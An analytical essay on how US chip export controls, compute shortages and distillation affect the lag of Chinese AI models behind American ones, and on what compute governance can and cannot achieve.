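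A delay at Z.ai is stronger evidence that distillation contributes to Chinese models. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026. The Business Times reported that it missed this date, partly because of American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter. If copied answers had contributed little, blocking them should not have caused a delay. But this is one anonymous account of one model, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

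On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size. If so, better methods can make up for some of the lost access.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results in cyber tests. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers can copy only the answers that model gives, and American companies block many requests for help with hacking. This blocking cannot explain K3's low score in advanced mathematics, where the American models answer freely. Copied answers may be a poor way to learn the hardest tasks. Moonshot may also have put more effort into coding, which its customers pay for.

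Distillation works only while someone else is ahead and sells access to the better model. It can keep a follower close behind for years without helping it take the lead. Chinese companies could therefore be only a few months behind despite a large shortage of chips, and that shortage could matter much more if American companies manage to protect their models from distillation or stop selling access to the best ones.

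### Models that companies have not released

These estimates mostly compare released models, while developers often have better ones in testing. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. A Chinese model that matched o3 a year after its release would be 12 months behind by Epoch AI's method, but 16 months behind if counted from the announcement.

The true lag is longer than the measured one only if American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do. If the difference were three months, an average lag of seven months would become ten. Competition pushes companies to release models quickly, while safety testing and a shortage of chips to serve users delay releases. Nobody outside the companies has a reliable figure for the average delay in either country. Even an extra four months would bring CAISI's eight-month estimate to only a year, half the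 lower end of Scharre's range.

### Signs that chips are short

The compute shortage at Chinese companies shows most clearly in how they serve customers. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions days after K3's release because it lacked the compute to meet demand. In October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which came close to Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of computer tasks. *KIMI之殇* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes subscribers who used up their allowance after a few complex jobs. One developer calculated that the old subscription had provided 1.94 times as much use as the new one, but tested only two accounts.

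Rising demand has contributed to the chip shortage, along with export controls. Huxiu reports that daily use of AI models in China nearly quadrupled between December 2025 and June 2026, to about 500 trillion tokens. American companies are short of chips too, but they can order Nvidia's best ones, while Moonshot has to divide a restricted supply between customers and research. A company that prioritizes research when dividing its chips can keep its models close to the frontier while far fewer people can use them, and a capability lag would not reflect that reduced access.

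The effect on development may now be growing. Moonshot expects that the time between its major releases would double without overseas computing. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but the new limits on rented chips could delay it until at least the first quarter of 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the chip rules and the campaign against distillation. These delays are expectations, mostly from unnamed people, and the companies may find other suppliers or methods.

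### The missing comparison

A measured lag cannot show what the controls achieved, because

effect of the controls = observed lag − lag without controls

and nobody observes the last term. Suppose the lag is seven months. If Chinese companies would have drawn level without the controls, the controls account for all seven. If they would have been five months behind anyway, because they have less money or entered the field later, the controls account for two.

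Data on Chinese models from before the controls does not help much. Epoch AI's index starts in January 2023, three months after the first rules, and few people were comparing chatbots before then. Later changes to the rules are also hard to use as a test, because companies keep training on chips they already own.

Chinese companies can also be compared with followers that can buy any chip. The French company Mistral released Medium 3 in May 2025. It scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139 that DeepSeek had reached in January, though the estimate for Mistral is very uncertain. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 in April, below DeepSeek's March update to V3. Access to chips was not enough to put either company ahead of DeepSeek. This could mean that chips matter less than skill, or that DeepSeek would have challenged the American leaders if it had been able to buy more chips. Following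 both groups for several years would be more useful, because tighter controls should make Chinese companies lose ground to the unrestricted followers.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips offers a better test. It should hurt companies that train abroad more than those with enough chips at home. Researchers could compare how release intervals and scores change, from before the rule to after it, at companies that lost rented chips and at those that did not. Barriers to distillation went up at about the same time, but they affect both groups, so the comparison would largely remove their influence if both groups had relied equally on copying. Because the licence deadline for existing data centres is in February 2027 and new models take months to train, results are unlikely before the second half of that year.

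Researchers would also need a more sensitive measure than the lag. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to double the compute gap. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that doubling would add only three months to the lag. The measured lag has varied between 4 and 14 months since 2023, so an effect that small would be easy to miss for years. The size of Chinese training runs, the time between releases and the limits companies place on their customers should change sooner.

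## Deciding what control of compute can slow

A delay of a few months is a success or a failure only in relation to some aim, and people who favour control of compute have at least four. They may want to delay a rival's best model, limit how widely the rival can run its models, keep a dangerous ability from spreading, or slow AI development everywhere. Export controls on chips serve some of these aims much better than others:

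| Aim | What export controls can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a rival's best model | Months, or more if the rival's compute stops growing | One training run needs only a small share of a country's chips |
| Limit how widely a rival runs its models | A lasting difference in quantity | Each task gets cheaper to run |
| Keep a given ability from spreading | Some extra time | Better methods and copied models |
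| Slow AI worldwide | Almost nothing while chips are scarce | Other buyers take the chips |

### Why compute is a practical lever

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it is detectable, quantifiable and excludable (whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it), and because few companies supply it. Few buildings can house a large training run. In 2023, only around 140 data centres worldwide drew more than 100 megawatts. The supply chain also has bottlenecks besides TSMC. Nvidia designs over 90% of data-centre GPUs, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC needs.

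Rules on AI chips can also be narrow. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, so a government can restrict them without restricting the chips in phones and laptops.

These properties have limits. A country could hide a data centre underground, and satellite images do not show which model is running inside even a visible one. The properties also apply to the chips but not to the finished model, which is hard to detect and easy to copy.

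### Objections and replies

Better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability, so any limit on compute becomes less effective over time. Sastry and colleagues argue that this is a much greater problem for efforts to contain a capability than for efforts to keep a lead, because the biggest spenders also benefit from better methods.

The copying of trained models is harder to slow by controlling compute. Training a model takes a great deal of compute, but anyone who obtains its parameters can run a few copies with little. Researchers needed only $200 and one GPU to remove the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose parameters were public. Sastry and colleagues treat this as a reason to regulate development as well as use, because officials cannot reliably find every copy afterwards.

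Another objection is that training compute predicts risk poorly. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, criticises laws that single out models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and points out that lawmakers never justified those numbers. Better data, post-training and extra inference compute can make a model more capable without a larger pretraining run. Hooker also lists small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which beats BLOOM with 4.5% of its parameters. Those examples compare parameters rather than compute, but by the 6 × N × D rule, a model with a twentieth of the parameters takes as much compute if it trains on 20 times as many tokens.

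Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* answers that the most advanced language models have consistently used the most training compute. That was true in the GPT-4 era, but GPT-5 broke the pattern. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes a more durable case for thresholds as one tool among many, to be combined with tests of what models can do. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that changes each year based on the models released. This dispute matters most when the goal is to contain a particular ability. It matters less for export controls that aim at a general shortage of compute, because those do not require officials to know which model will be dangerous.

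In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Caputo argues that if larger pretraining runs stop producing better models, companies will need fewer chips, chips will become plentiful, and restricting them will be useless. Demand has instead risen. According to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, customers wanted three times as many of TSMC's most advanced wafers as it could make. Caputo had allowed for this, noting that inference, synthetic data and automated research could all make compute important again.

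Chips have therefore remained valuable, but limits on training compute alone now miss more of the gains in AI capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists inference, distillation and fine-tuning as ways to gain capability without crossing a training-compute threshold. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

### Delaying a rival's best model

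Export controls would find it hard to stop a single training run. Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, about 1% of what China's estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents could supply in a year. Many companies share those chips, and some of the chips are poorly suited to training, but one well-supported developer could gather enough for a run of that size.

The growth rate matters more for this aim than for any other. After two years, the largest run would need about a quarter of that same supply if it grows fivefold a year, but only about 5% if it doubles every ten months. Export controls could therefore delay China's best models more in the late 2020s than they have so far, provided training runs keep growing and China's supply does not keep up.

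Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that closing loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that stricter rules would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year and both sides share new methods, an 11-fold advantage gives a lead of only about 11 months, and a 24-month lead would require a 225-fold advantage. A 24-month lead is therefore plausible only if China's compute grows much more slowly than America's or if American methods stop spreading.

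### Limiting how widely a rival can run its models

Lennart Heim, a co-author of the 2022 study of training compute, argues in a 2025 commentary for RAND that export controls affect an ecosystem more than any one model. He compares AI chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but cannot make many, try out many designs or spread its costs over large volumes. Similarly, a country short of chips can train a competitive model but will have fewer leading companies, experiments and users.

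Heim pictures AI systems as virtual employees, and expects a country with ten times the compute to be able to field about ten times as many. He put the American advantage at roughly that level in April 2025, although the shares in his chart, 77% and 12% of the world's compute, imply a little over six times. The reasoning is easiest to check when written out for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision:

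number of agents = (total compute × share used for agents) / compute per agent

A country with ten times as much compute as another runs ten times as many AI agents only if both devote the same share of their compute to agents and each agent needs the same amount.

Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, but they were still about eight months behind at the end of that year. The shortage he described has since become visible in the limits that companies such as Moonshot place on their customers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's cloud partners abroad faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. Use of AI models in China still grew rapidly in 2026, so the controls have restricted this growth without stopping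 it.

Agents that do research make this kind of capacity more valuable. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that frontier models were increasingly conducting AI research themselves. IFP cites a forecast that inference would take up to two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, and lists agents and AI-assisted research among the reasons for rising demand. A research agent needs compute both to run and to test its ideas, so a country with more chips can pursue more ideas at once. Anthropic argues that this advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into better models.

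Ten times as many agents would not necessarily make research ten times as fast. In the model of algorithmic progress that Whitfill and colleagues use, research speed is proportional to experimental compute raised to the power λ. If λ were 0.5, ten times the compute would make research only 3.2 times as fast. Some of the discoveries would also spread to the country with fewer agents.

The effect is weaker still because the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute could, in about 11 months, run as many agents of that ability as the leader runs today. The real delay would be longer, because some of the fall comes from newer chips, which export controls would keep from that country. By then the leader would also have better agents and more of them. Heim's argument is therefore stronger for how much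 work a country can do with AI at any one time than for how long a particular ability stays out of its reach.

### Keeping a given ability from spreading

Chip controls mainly delay access to a given AI capability, because the cost of training a model to that level falls over time. In an early example from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

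The same arithmetic applies to large models. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek pretrained V3 with about a 150th of that, in less than two months on 2,048 chips. If the compute needed for the ability falls threefold a year, a run of V3's size would be enough after about four and a half years, or after a little over two years if it falls tenfold a year.

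Some abilities don't require a large training run. DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 took less than 10^23 FLOP. For this reason, a 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold for models trained on biological data at 10^23, a thousandth of the general threshold. A chip control strict enough to prevent runs that small would also affect much harmless research.

Abilities spread even faster when a model's weights are open, because chip controls then limit only how many copies a rival can run. Restricting access to the weights would slow that spread more than chip controls would, as long as nobody stole them.

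The extra time is useful if someone uses it to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. A six-month head start could therefore prevent considerable harm in computer security. It would help less where attack is much easier than defence, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* suggests may be true of biotechnology.

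### Slowing AI development everywhere

Export controls change who gets chips. When buyers want more chips than factories can make, the chips a Chinese company cannot buy go to someone else, most likely an American frontier AI company.

Nvidia's production in early 2026 shows how this works. After the US government agreed to allow H200 sales, Nvidia made about 250,000 of them for China, then reportedly paused while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. Meanwhile it used the manufacturing capacity for Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips, to meet American demand. The H200 competes with newer chips for advanced wafers, memory and packaging, all of which were scarce. IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, which use the same type of memory. The loss of processing performance would exceed China's gain:

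(75,000 × 36,000) / (100,000 × 15,824) ≈ 1.7

IFP estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of at most about one million H200s to China. If Nvidia made B200s instead, the United States would gain about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 7% of Nvidia's expected output for the year. If the largest training runs grew by the same 7%, American developers would reach each new level of effective compute about ten days sooner. Denying China these chips would therefore slightly speed up progress at the world's frontier.

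Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and IFP found only weak evidence that American customers wanted them at the price offered to China. Blocking their sale to China could leave them idle and reduce the compute in use worldwide. Export controls would also redirect fewer chips to other customers if supply caught up with demand, because factories might then respond to lost Chinese sales by making fewer chips.

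A general slowdown would have to limit the countries at the frontier too, above all the United States, where about three-quarters of the world's AI compute is located. Governments could cap the size of training runs at home, or they could limit the supply of chips to everyone. Sastry and colleagues describe two ways to do the latter:

- A quota would cap the number of AI chips made each year. It would raise prices and discourage investment in new factories.
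- A compute reserve would buy most new chips at market prices and release them gradually. In one example, it fills half of each order and holds the rest for at least six months. Governments would need a great deal of money for this, and whoever ran the reserve would have great power over the industry.

Neither would reverse progress, because developers would keep their existing chips and continue to find better methods.

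A country is unlikely to accept such limits unless it can check that others obey them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide pause triggered by thresholds of training compute, and says regulators must be able to revise these quickly as methods improve. Lowering the thresholds makes inspection harder. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, the threshold would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP within three years to hold ability constant. A developer could exceed that in the same 90 days with about 1,200 H100s, which are far easier to hide.

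Inspectors would also need to learn what a data centre is computing without seeing its owner's secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest technology that would show them only whether a computation complied with the rules, but it still needs research.

Export controls could make a later agreement harder to enforce. They give China a reason to build a supply chain without American involvement, and compute is governable partly because it now comes from so few suppliers. China's commerce ministry also says the November 2026 rule departs from what the two countries' leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, expects talks on AI safety to go best when the United States has a large lead.

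### What the main parties want

Anthropic supports tighter controls because it thinks the Chinese government could use advanced AI for repression, cyberattacks and war. It also argues that a close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models without enough testing. As evidence that safety practice is weaker in China, it says only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Anthropic competes with these developers and needs the same scarce chips, so it would gain commercially from the policy it recommends. It wants the United States to lead in AI rather than to slow AI everywhere, and it wants the country to adopt and export AI faster.

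Heim, writing for RAND, supports the controls but criticises their enforcement. He says Huawei got about three million chip dies, equivalent to roughly a million H100s, because TSMC failed to check a customer. He thinks the controls slow China by raising its costs but cannot prevent it from matching individual American models. RAND sells neither chips nor models, so it has less direct commercial interest in the outcome than Anthropic or Nvidia.

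Nvidia has the most obvious financial interest on the other side. Huang said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia also opposed the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill to give American buyers priority, and says in Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?* that its sales worldwide "do not deprive US customers of anything". In a public statement quoted by Gizmodo, Brad Carson, president of the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that every advanced chip sold abroad is one the United States cannot use. Nvidia's switch from H200s to Vera Rubins supports Carson on new production in 2026, but Nvidia has a better case for chips it had already made and could not sell at home.

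In November 2026, while Jensen Huang was briefly out of office as Nvidia's chief executive, his acting replacement said the company would stop selling H200s in China. Huang had returned by the time he testified to the Senate on 3 December. He accepted that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the hearing that she wanted to rein in AI development generally, but she treated sales to China as a separate question on which people who disagree about regulation could unite. She accused Huang of putting profit before national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

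The Chinese government calls the controls economic coercion and says the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its embassy in Washington has also warned of damage to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). China has an interest in making the controls look unjust and futile. Anthropic notes that executives at Chinese AI companies describe the chip shortage as a serious constraint, and that mainly officials and state media call the controls useless.

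The Chinese government also restricts imports of American chips. When it approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, it required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). A week later, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China. The Chinese government appears willing to accept a shortage now to protect the market for its own chips. If so, lifting the American controls would not by itself end the shortage.
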